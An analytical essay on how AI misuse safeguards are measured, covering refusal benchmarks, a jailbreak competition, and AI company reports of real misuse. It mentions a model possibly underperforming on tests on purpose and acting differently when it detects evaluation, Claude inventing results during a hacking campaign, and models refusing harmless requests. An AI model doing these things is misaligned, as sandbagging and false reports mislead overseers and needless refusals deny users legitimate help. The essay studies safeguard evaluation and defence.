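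OpenAI's own tests of GPT-6.2 Astra addressed some other weaknesses of question sets. In one that Turner describes, Bio-Probe, the model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. It uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so the model can't have read the answers during training. In another, by Sequitur Research, the model ran a simulated laboratory on its own through what would have been several weeks of work on harmless organisms. OpenAI had not yet decided what result on that test would be worrying, so even a low score could not rule out that the model had reached a threshold.

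A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra. The model's scores on OpenAI's tests for the High level in biology were also slightly lower, and Mowshowitz worries that it might be underperforming on purpose. There is no direct evidence of that here, and small drops on some tests are common between models. But the possibility is a reason not to treat a slightly lower score as proof that a model has become less capable.

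### Refusal-corrected scores

GPT-6.2 Astra's VCT result of about 61 per cent is refusal-corrected:

Refusal-corrected score = correct answers / (all questions − refused questions)

Suppose a model gets 322 questions, refuses 100 of them and answers 135 of the other 222 correctly. Its corrected score is 135/222, or 61 per cent. But someone who asked all 322 questions would get a correct answer to only 42 per cent of them. (These numbers are invented, since SecureBio's summary does not give the model's refusal rate on the VCT.)

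The correction also makes versions with different safeguards look alike. The four versions of GPT-6.2 Astra in SecureBio's VCT chart scored between about 59 and 62 per cent, but an ordinary customer might still have found one much less helpful than another.

The corrected score is also only an estimate of what the model knows. It assumes that the model would have done as well on the questions it refused as on those it answered. This is doubtful if the model refuses the most dangerous questions and those are also unusually hard or easy. In the invented example, the model might have known the answers to all 100 refused questions or none of them, so its true score could be anywhere from 42 to 73 per cent. A railfree version largely avoids the problem because it hardly ever refuses.

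The same caution applies to cybersecurity. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that AISI ran its tests with the cyber safeguards disabled, so the results do not reflect how the models perform in public use.

### The missing refusals

SecureBio's most important finding concerned refusals on the screening task:

| Version of GPT-6.2 Astra | Classifiers | Requests refused |
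|---|---|---|
| Railfree | Off | 0% |
| Early version | Off | 2.1% |
| Updated version | Off | 100% |
| Three production versions | On | 100% |

The early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused almost no requests on this task, whereas earlier OpenAI models that SecureBio had tested before release with the classifiers off, such as GPT-6 Astra, had refused all of them. In some cases it replaced the dangerous DNA sequence with a harmless one and kept helping. SecureBio considers this only partly reassuring, because someone could apply the same help to a dangerous sequence.

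After SecureBio's interim report, OpenAI provided an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers. Mowshowitz also quotes OpenAI as saying it had adjusted the model's refusals of high-risk requests after the model became less resistant to jailbreaks. This may be the same correction or a separate one.

The fault would not have affected ordinary customers directly, because the classifiers blocked every request in the production versions. But classifiers can fail, and OpenAI can switch them off for trusted users. Suppose, for illustration, that the model and the classifiers each miss 5 per cent of dangerous requests, independently of each other. Then 0.25 per cent get past both. If the model stops refusing, 5 per cent get through, twenty times as many. In practice the benefit of a second layer is probably smaller, because a request that gets past one layer may also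 get past the other.

A fixed test was well suited to finding this fault. SecureBio had already given the same requests to earlier models, so the fall from 100 per cent to 2.1 per cent was obvious, even though nobody knew exactly how dangerous any single answer would have been. SecureBio could then repeat the test on the updated version within days. A capability test would not have revealed the fault, because the model's ability on the task had barely changed. A safeguard test of the production version would not have revealed it either, because the classifiers hid the model's behaviour.

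The repeat test is weaker evidence than the first, however, because OpenAI knew by then which task had gone wrong. A developer can correct such a fault by making the model more careful about dangerous biology in general, or by teaching it to refuse requests that closely resemble the ones in the test. Either correction would produce a score of 100 per cent. A tester could distinguish between them by holding back some requests until after the correction.

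### How BioTIER measures refusals

The screening task covers only one kind of danger. BioTIER is much broader. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, explain that 15 specialists with PhDs wrote its 542 prompts, and that each prompt had to pass three rounds of expert review. The prompts fall into three groups:

- 249 concern the most dangerous topics, which a model should refuse to discuss with general users.
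- 149 concern legitimate research that people could misuse, which a model should discuss only with verified researchers.
- 144 are harmless and should always get an answer, although many are deliberately close to the dangerous topics.

A model gets one score for refusing prompts in the first two groups and another for answering those in the third. Both are needed because a model that refused everything would get full marks on the first. If the company's system does not block a request, three smaller AI models vote on whether the answer contains what the user asked for. A useful answer counts as an answer even if it includes a warning, and a vague reply counts as a refusal. Marshall and colleagues ran every prompt ten times on each model.

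They tested 52 models from ten developers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4 per cent of the dangerous prompts, the highest share, but answered only 76.3 per cent of the harmless ones, the lowest. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused just 5.6 per cent of the dangerous prompts. Most models answered more than 98 per cent of the harmless ones. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* states that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66 per cent of the high-risk prompts and answered 99 per cent of the safe ones.

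One of the most dangerous topics, which Marshall and colleagues do not name, accounted for 42 to 45 per cent of the dangerous prompts that the four strictest models answered. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on that topic. A company that looked only at its model's overall figure of 95 per cent would have had no reason to suspect this gap.

An average refusal rate may also hide which prompts a model refuses most often. Reflection AI reports that its open-weight model, Beam, refused 64.6 per cent of the dangerous prompts, the second-highest share among the 13 models it compared. Yet Beam refused a slightly smaller share of prompts on the most dangerous topics (62.9 per cent) than on research that verified scientists should be able to discuss (67.3 per cent), when it should have refused a larger one.

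One company's strict refusals also offer limited protection if people can use another company's model. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 dangerous prompts, and six models together answered 388. BioTIER records whether a model provides the requested information, not whether that information is correct or would work, and the most permissive models are often less capable. Marshall and colleagues therefore treat the score as a measure of a model's refusal policy, not of uplift.

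SecureBio developed BioTIER and so has an interest in it. Several AI companies helped fund BioTIER, but Marshall and colleagues state that the funders had no role in choosing the prompts or analysing the results.

### How refusals change after release

A system card reports how safeguards performed around the time of release, but companies keep changing them afterwards. Marshall and colleagues discovered how much this matters when they repeated BioTIER on four models in July 2026, a few weeks after the first runs. SecureBio then began to run it regularly, as SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes. The results include these changes:

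| Model | Period in 2026 | Dangerous prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May to July | 94.9% to 95.0% | Almost unchanged |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | May to July | 45.5% to 73.5% | Almost unchanged |
| GPT-5.5 | May to July | 67.2% to 52.3% | Almost unchanged |
| Grok 4.20 | May to July | 80.2% to 68.0% | Almost unchanged |
| Grok 4.7 | Early October to early November | 88.5% to about 80% | Slight increase |
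| Claude Opus 5.5 | 29 October to 5 November | About 99% throughout | 37.3% to 56.7% |

GPT-5.5 answered 33 per cent of the dangerous prompts in May and 48 per cent in July, so the May result was no longer an accurate measure of its safeguards.

What a model refuses can change even when the underlying model doesn't. When Gemini 3.1 Pro became stricter, its refusals changed from replies written by the model to blocks imposed by Google's system, which suggests that Google had added or tightened a filter. Within a single week, Claude Opus 5.5 began answering many more harmless questions while still refusing nearly all the dangerous ones. Four days later, in the system card for its next models, Anthropic said it had continued to reduce the number of harmless requests that its classifiers blocked by mistake.

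These two cases also suggest that a company doesn't always have to choose between safety and usefulness. Gemini 3.1 Pro became safer without refusing more harmless requests, and Claude Opus 5.5 became more useful without answering noticeably more dangerous ones. A company with poorly targeted filters can improve one score without lowering the other much. This may be harder for a company whose filters are already precise.

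Safeguard results should therefore include the date of testing. SecureBio's result of 100 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra applies to the versions it tested before 13 November. It is good evidence about the model at launch, but OpenAI could loosen or tighten the classifiers the following month without releasing a new model.

### Gray Swan's attackers

BioTIER sends each request as a single message in English and makes no attempt to get around a refusal. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, measures how well safeguards withstand people who do try. It runs public competitions in which participants attack anonymous models for prizes, and uses attacks from these competitions in its own benchmarks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a model's safeguards fail within one attempt:

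| Model | Help with chemical weapons | Help with biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These figures are more informative about determined misuse than a refusal rate on plain requests, because the attacks come from people who changed their approach until something worked. But once the attacks are part of a benchmark, they no longer change. People may have developed them against older models, and a new model may resist them while remaining open to attacks nobody has tried yet.

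A company cannot tell from a success rate per attempt how likely a persistent attacker is to succeed. If attempts were independent, a 2.9 per cent chance per attempt would give about a 95 per cent chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. At the other extreme, 2.9 per cent of attacks might always work and the rest never. Repeating a failed attack would then never succeed, but anyone who knew a successful one could use it every time.

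Gray Swan's competition in November 2026 suggests that success at getting past safeguards is very uneven. Its 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages, of which 157,308, or 2.8 per cent, got past a model's safeguards. About a quarter of the participants (1,179 people) succeeded, averaging 133 successes each. Some of the others may have given up after a few messages, so the figures do not separate skill from persistence. Still, the 2.8 per cent average does not describe the typical participant, who never succeeded, or the best ones.

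The rate also leaves out what the company does between attempts. OpenAI can make GPT-6 Astra stricter with users who appear risky. If GPT-6.2 Astra has a similar system that detects the first nine failed attempts, the tenth may face stricter safeguards than the first. An attacker with many accounts could avoid some of these restrictions. A success in the benchmark means that the safeguards failed, but a person would still be a long way from completing a weapon.

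### Publishing results with and without safeguards

SecureBio's use of several versions resembles a proposal from March 2025. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that developers should publish test results for their models both before and after adding safeguards, because either result alone can mislead. They distinguish four cases:

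| | Refuses dangerous requests | Often complies with them |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous capability found without safeguards | Probably safe to release, even as open weights | May be safe to release, but the developer needs better safeguards before its next model |
| Dangerous capability found without safeguards | May be safe on the company's own servers, with restrictions, but not as open weights | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

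Few companies at the time published dangerous-capability results for their models both with and without safeguards. Bowen and colleagues credited OpenAI with doing so for its o1 model. Google had reported only on Gemini 1.5 with safeguards, and Anthropic only on versions of Claude that rarely refused. DeepSeek and Alibaba had published neither kind of result. Outside evaluators, including METR and the British government's institute, had mostly tested models with their safeguards on, so SecureBio's access to a railfree version of GPT-6.2 Astra was a considerable improvement.

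Publishing detailed results from tests run without safeguards could show criminals which models are worth attacking, so Bowen and colleagues would let companies publish only whether a model had crossed certain thresholds and give the details to government bodies. They want the law to require this disclosure because a voluntary system lets a company publish whichever result looks better.

Testing only the railfree and production versions of GPT-6.2 Astra would not have revealed the fault. Both before and after OpenAI corrected it, the railfree version refused nothing and the production versions refused everything, as they should. The fault appeared only in the version with the model's own safeguards and no classifiers. A developer with several layers of protection therefore has to test them separately as well as together.

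### The FUSE framework

Results for capability and refusals are hard to combine if they come from different tests, scales and models. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, propose a common procedure that gives each model a profile:

φ = ⟨K, D, (RR, H)⟩

K is the model's dangerous knowledge, estimated from multiple-choice questions. D is how well the model's defences withstand an AI agent playing an attacker over several rounds of conversation. RR is the share of separate, open-ended dangerous requests that get no harmful answer, and H is how usable the content is when the model does answer.

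Jin and colleagues do not combine these into one number. In an invented example, model A refuses 95 of 100 dangerous requests, and its five answers each score 80 out of 100 for harm. Model B refuses only 60, but its 40 answers each score 15. The average harm per request is 4 points for A and 6 for B, so B looks worse. Yet an attacker who keeps trying until a request succeeds will get a much more dangerous answer from A. A regulator might therefore prefer A if it is worried about casual misuse, but B if it is worried about a few determined groups.

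Jin and colleagues tested 12 commercial models on chemical and biological dangers and found that the measures were only weakly to moderately related, so a model's score on one is a poor guide to its scores on the others. Models with similar knowledge differed greatly in their defences. When strong defences failed, the models' answers were no less usable than those from models with weaker defences. Over 41 months of releases, knowledge increased in every family of models, but defences improved in only some.

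The scores are still rough. Three human experts largely agreed with one another, but on a 100-point scale the AI grader scored models 23.8 points higher than the experts did for defence and 18.4 points higher for harm. The grader ranked the models' responses in a broadly similar order to the experts, so Jin and colleagues use it to rank models and not to measure absolute risk.

FUSE also tests models as companies sell them, so it can't replace tests of models without safeguards. A company's filters can stop a request before the model replies, and Jin and colleagues found that filters blocked up to 78.6 per cent of requests to one model. Where they can, they count these blocks separately from the model's own refusals, which is similar to SecureBio's comparison of versions. But FUSE does not cover agents that work alone for long periods, and SecureBio discovered GPT-6.2 Astra's missing refusals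 on an agent task.

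## Anthropic's records of real misuse

SecureBio's testers and Gray Swan's competitors imitate people who want to misuse AI. Anthropic has published records of people who did misuse it, based on activity in its own customers' accounts. The records describe spies, criminals and scientists, some of whom worked with Claude for weeks or months. The records are direct evidence of how people misuse a model, but they seldom show how much harm the model added.

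### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its programming agent. Over the next ten days it uncovered an espionage campaign by a group that it believes, with high confidence, worked for the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) reports that the group attacked about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group broke into a handful of them.

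People chose the targets, and Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Claude mapped networks, looked for flaws, wrote exploits, collected passwords and sorted stolen data by its value to the spies. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In a shorter summary, Anthropic says people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign.

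These figures show how the group divided the work between people and the model, but they don't measure how much more it achieved by using the model. A group that leaves 85 per cent of its work to a model may break into many more organisations than before, or into the same number with fewer staff. This group relied mostly on standard, freely available hacking tools, so a large enough team of skilled people could probably have carried out the same attacks, though more slowly.

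Claude often exaggerated its findings and occasionally invented them, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the hackers had to check its results. A false claim of success scores zero in a capture-the-flag exercise, but in the campaign it only took up the hackers' time, because they could discard the false results and use the true ones.

Outsiders can't check most of these figures because only Anthropic has the records of what Claude did. Anthropic first wrote in its summary that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this a day later to thousands of requests, often several per second. The corrected rate is still faster than any person could work, but hundreds of times slower than the original claim.

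### A year of banned accounts

One campaign can't show which kinds of misuse are common. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It includes only accounts with enough detail to classify, so the 832 are not a random sample of banned accounts. It sorts 13,873 observed actions using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods.

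Most of these users wanted help preparing attacks. Of the 832 accounts, 574 (69 per cent) used Claude to develop tools, mainly malware. Only 54 (6.5 per cent) used it to move from one computer to another inside a network they had already entered.

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding up points for the threat the user posed, Claude's contribution and the actual or potential impact. Cybersecurity analysts traditionally multiply such factors instead. Suppose an account gets 30 points for the user, 30 for Claude's contribution and none for impact, because nobody knows of a victim. The sum is 60, but the product would be zero. Adding makes it easier to notice dangerous accounts early, but it also lets an account get a high score without having harmed anyone. Guru and colleagues warn that the scores don't predict whether an attack will succeed.

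The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second. Misuse may have become more dangerous, but better detection could produce the same change. Suppose there are 1,000 low-risk and 1,000 higher-risk accounts in each half, and in the first half Anthropic detects 200 of the low-risk accounts and 100 of the higher-risk ones. Higher-risk accounts then make up 33 per cent of those detected. If better methods catch 250 higher-risk accounts in the second half but still only 200 low-risk ones, the share rises to 56 per cent even though nobody's behaviour has changed.

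Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed, but they also found that users were moving from preparation to work inside victims' networks. For instance, tool development fell by 12 per cent, while attempts to list the accounts on a network rose by 8.9 per cent. This is some evidence that behaviour really changed, though detection methods that are particularly good at catching live intrusions could produce the same shift.

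The number of techniques an account used was a poor guide to its risk. The 2025 espionage group got the maximum risk score of 100 with 30 techniques, about as many as each of dozens of medium-risk accounts used. It stood out because it had built software that let Claude carry out one step after another with little supervision. A set of questions about separate techniques would miss this difference. AISI's cyber ranges come closer to measuring it, since they require a model to link many steps together.

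### Hacking campaigns in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (10 September 2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic selected the most notable and novel cases and says they are not typical. The hackers in these cases all used Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, not the more capable Fable and Mythos models.

| Who | What they wanted | What they achieved |
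|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking spies | Government, military and drone secrets, mainly from Ukraine and Europe | Targeted more than 20 organisations, took emails from at least eight and stole over 300,000 identity records from a North African authority |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group | Data to sell or use for extortion | Took the data of about 200 customers of one software company, and login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours |
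| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Flaws in security products, and access to about 50 organisations | Found more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month and stole student and citizen records |
| One French-speaking activist | Data from European political parties, media and think tanks | Broke into at least four websites and took about 140,000 records, some with people's political opinions |
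| Russian-speaking criminal | AI companies' access keys and an unreleased Claude model | Attacked about 30 AI companies in four days but never reached the model |

CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* summarises Anthropic's main conclusion that AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers once had over lone criminals. The cases clearly show that small groups now run large campaigns, but it is harder to tell whether AI is the reason. Anthropic acknowledges that criminals searched the internet for ways into networks and resold access before they had AI. The two undergraduates were studying computer engineering, and one had interned at a security company.

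Anthropic describes the zero-days as possible findings and does not say how many would have worked against a real target. Claude made false reports during the 2025 campaign, which is a reason not to count every flaw a model reports.

### Biology research with unclear aims

The September report also describes five cases in biology. As far as Anthropic knows, no private company had previously published evidence that people might be using its products to develop biological weapons. The users were working scientists who got around Anthropic's regional restrictions. Anthropic withholds their names, institutions and countries, and says it is not claiming that they intended harm.

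| Subject | Claude's contribution | Why the aim is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more dangerous | Safeguards blocked the grant application, but Claude later helped edit research documents | The work could lead to vaccines, but a military institute was to carry it out |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Help with planning studies and analysing data | The results could help people recognise a dangerous natural strain or create one |
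| How orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade the immune system | A complete draft of a grant application in about an hour | The project aimed to weaken a virus, but the knowledge could also help someone strengthen one |
| A catalogue of animal venoms and a system for designing similar molecules | Help with building both | The stated goal was new medicines, but some of the molecules could paralyse people |
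| Computer redesign of toxins | Help with the research and with progress reports | The researcher described the goals as largely medical but asked Claude to keep the reports vague |

In the bird flu case, the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic's classifiers block such work on its stronger models, so the researcher used two weaker ones, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that these models gave limited uplift, mostly by doing clerical work on data analysis and study design.

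Anthropic treats the scientists' hidden identities as a warning sign. Hiding an identity is weak evidence of a dangerous purpose, because a scientist in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve has to hide their location even to use Claude for cancer research. Vague progress reports are a little more suspicious, but researchers have ordinary reasons for secrecy. But Anthropic points out that most of the thousands of researchers in the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme believed they were doing basic or defensive work, so a scientist may describe a project honestly and still be wrong about its purpose.

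The company also examined 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable potential for misuse. Anthropic concludes that state-linked researchers use Claude for work that has dangerous applications, but it does not conclude that Claude is creating an imminent biological threat.

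Most of the tests and safeguards were designed with a different kind of user in mind. Anthropic designed its main biological classifier to keep novices away from known weapons capable of catastrophic harm, so it did little to hinder the orthopoxvirus, venom and toxin projects. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the company considered its 2025 models well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that it can no longer say this about its current ones.

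A static safeguard test would also have trouble with these cases because it needs a correct answer for every prompt. For the orthopoxvirus application, that answer depends on who is asking and why. BioTIER reserves one category of research for verified scientists, but the text of a prompt can't show who wrote it.

### How campaigns differ from test items

The recorded cases differ from a typical static test item in several ways:

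| | Static test item | Recorded misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | One answer or one session | Often weeks or months |
| Tools | Whatever the tester supplies | Hacking software, stolen accounts and other AI models |
| After a failure | The attempt scores zero | The user looks for the cause and tries again |
| A single request | Openly dangerous, or a practice exercise | Often looks like ordinary work |
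| Success | The answer or result satisfies a fixed rule | The user gets data, money or a working device |

The Russian-speaking spies' AI agents checked whether security products had detected the group's malware and, if so, revised it until the products no longer recognised it. A test that scored only the first version would have measured how often the model succeeds on its first attempt, which mattered little to the spies because their agents could keep revising.

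Another group, in northern Yemen, used Claude to write guidance software for missiles and rockets. They test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that they produced a working weapon. The VCT's single-turn questions leave out this kind of follow-up.

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) found that people can spread misuse over many requests that each look harmless, which tests of single requests miss. In one of Anthropic's cases, a procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to find suppliers, ask for prices and draft tender documents. Only the manager's briefings revealed that the purpose was to get around European trade controls, probably for Russian government and defence customers. A model given only one of the price requests in a safeguard test would be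 right to help.

Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user, but Anthropic found its safeguards less consistent when the user continued the same project in smaller pieces. A test using only openly malicious requests would have missed this inconsistency.

Testers can narrow some of these gaps, for instance with long tasks like AISI's. It is harder to write a fixed test for a user who changes the goal halfway through, because the scoring rule has to define success in advance.

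### From 500 prompts to a million requests

Large-scale misuse also exposes the limits of a perfect result on a safeguard test. Suppose a developer sends a model 500 dangerous prompts and the model refuses all of them. If the model's true failure rate is p and the prompts are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰. At 95 per cent confidence, the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

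(1 − p)⁵⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/500) ≈ 0.006

The model could therefore still fail on up to about 0.6 per cent of such prompts, or 6,000 in a million. To lower this limit to one in a million, the developer would need to test about three million prompts without a failure.

Even this calculation assumes that the test prompts and the requests people send after release are random samples from the same population. But someone who finds a request that works can keep sending variations of it, so a weakness that affects one test prompt in a thousand may affect nearly everything that person sends. Users also write in other languages, attach files and continue earlier conversations, and a set of 500 prompts can cover only some of this.

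In an extreme case, a Chinese app studio used Claude to pose as people on more than 20 dating apps that the studio advertised as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 of these invented people, who talked to at least 25,000 real ones. Claude produced about 2.36 million messages. At a failure rate of 0.6 per cent, about 14,000 of those would be harmful, but Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange that Anthropic sampled.

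The 500-prompt test would not have predicted this, because each conversation looked like ordinary role-play and a grader would probably have marked the replies as harmless. The harm came from the deception and from users' payments to keep talking, neither of which was visible in a single exchange.

The figure of 6,000 can also be too high. Most customers never send anything like the test prompts, so a million requests from the general public would contain far fewer failures. Not every failure does harm, either. One useful answer may be enough for someone who needs a single missing fact, but most of the campaigns needed the model's help repeatedly, so an occasional failure would not have sustained them.

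### What the records leave out

Anthropic's records contain only misuse that the company detected, so they can't show how often people misuse Claude or how many do so unnoticed. The users it caught may also have been less careful than those it missed. One ShinyHunters affiliate, for example, exposed the address of one of their own servers and several of their passwords.

Nobody knows what these people would have done without Claude. Anthropic judges uplift by the speed, scale and depth of an operation, but it has no comparison group like the one in Active Site's trial. In one ShinyHunters case, hackers went from a single stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A researcher would need to know how long the same hackers take without AI to work out how much of that speed was due to it.

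The total damage in a campaign does set an upper limit on what the model added. If criminals stole data from 200 organisations with Claude's help and could have stolen it from 150 without, the model added 50. The figure of 150 is invented, and the true number could be anything from zero to 200. In the biology cases even the total is unclear, because Anthropic doesn't report that anyone was harmed.

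The records are also out of date by the time they appear. The espionage group used the Claude models of September 2025, and hackers with the models of late 2026 could probably do more. Apart from one case of another company copying a model's abilities, Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable and Mythos models in the period its September report covers. That may mean their safeguards work well, but fewer people had access to these models, and some misuse may have gone undetected.

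Anthropic also decides which cases to publish. It may benefit from appearing vigilant, and ABC News notes that it was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn. But publishing these cases also shows that criminals find its product useful. These conflicting incentives are a reason to compare the records with other companies' findings, but not a good reason to dismiss them.

### Reports from Google and OpenAI

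Google also publishes regular reports on misuse, and its findings were more modest at first. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers becoming more productive in late 2025 by using AI to research targets, deceive people and write malware. The May edition still found that attackers most often used AI as ordinary customers do, for research and troubleshooting. This is consistent with the study of 832 accounts, in which most users wanted help with preparation.

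The May edition also described the first zero-day exploit that Google believes criminals developed with AI. The criminals planned to use it against many targets at once, but Google may have found it in time to prevent this. Google inferred that AI was involved because the code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. Google doesn't think the criminals used its own model, Gemini. The exploit let an attacker skip the second step of a login but still required a valid password, so it was far less powerful than the attacks on a browser and an operating system in OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra.

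Later reports from Google are closer to Anthropic's account. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes a 2026 case in which attackers used AI agents to break into a cloud system, then plan and carry out a mass theft of passwords, in less than six hours. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) covers a case that Google made public in November. Anthropic had described the 2025 campaign it reported as the first large cyberattack without substantial human intervention, although people still approved its main steps.

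According to Otto, the automated tools in Google's case worked quickly but left obvious traces. In its tests, GPT-6 Astra had also made almost no progress at evading detection.

OpenAI's reports give a different impression. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), published a month before Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign, found that attackers were adding AI to their existing methods rather than building new ones around it. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) is mostly about scams and influence operations, and its table of contents lists no biology cases. The companies may attract different users, look for different things or choose different cases to publish, so the contrast does not show that any of them is wrong.

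OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes people who used ChatGPT to promote a fake think tank, complete with copied academic work and an index that made Russia look good. The campaign was elaborate, but it seems to have reached relatively small audiences and had little effect. A count of such cases would therefore overstate the harm if it treated every detected operation as successful.

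### Monitoring after release

Defenders of static tests can reply that the tests don't have to catch everything, because a company can monitor how people use a model after release. Monitoring does cover part of what the tests miss, since a company can look at everything an account does over several weeks, including requests that seem harmless one at a time.

Suppose 1 per cent of an ordinary customer's requests look suspicious, compared with 5 per cent of an attacker's. It is hard to tell from one suspicious request who sent it. But after 1,000 requests each, the customer will have sent about 10 suspicious ones and the attacker about 50, which is a clear difference.

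The chikungunya case began when a classifier blocked one request. Anthropic's investigators then discovered a platform that served dozens of researchers. The company also used what it learned from the espionage campaign and the banned accounts to improve its classifiers. Monitoring can reveal dangers that nobody thought to test for, and testers can write new items based on them.

But monitoring usually detects misuse only after it has begun. By the time Anthropic stopped the espionage campaign, the hackers had broken into several organisations. This delay may be acceptable for a scam that a company can stop after the first few victims, but much less so for a biological weapon, where a single success could cause a catastrophe. Tests before release therefore matter more in biology, even though they are harder to interpret.

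Attackers can also make their activity harder to connect. If the attacker in the example spread the 1,000 requests over 100 accounts, about 60 of them would show nothing suspicious. The French-speaking activist used stolen access keys for a month, so the activity appeared to come from Anthropic's legitimate customers. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the chikungunya platform, the platform's operator regained access within days.

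Each company also sees only the part of an operation that uses its own models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers usually combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use several AI models. The chikungunya platform used another company's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic shared its findings with other AI companies, and this can help if those companies also monitor their users.

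A developer can't monitor a downloaded model, because people run it on their own computers. In Mali, a consultant probably working for the state intelligence service used Claude to build a system for watching about 25 million phone SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, but the finished system runs on local models, so the ban could stop only further work with Claude. The developer of an open-weight model can't cut off any user once the model is released, and has to base the release decision largely on tests whose scores are only lower bounds on what the model can do.
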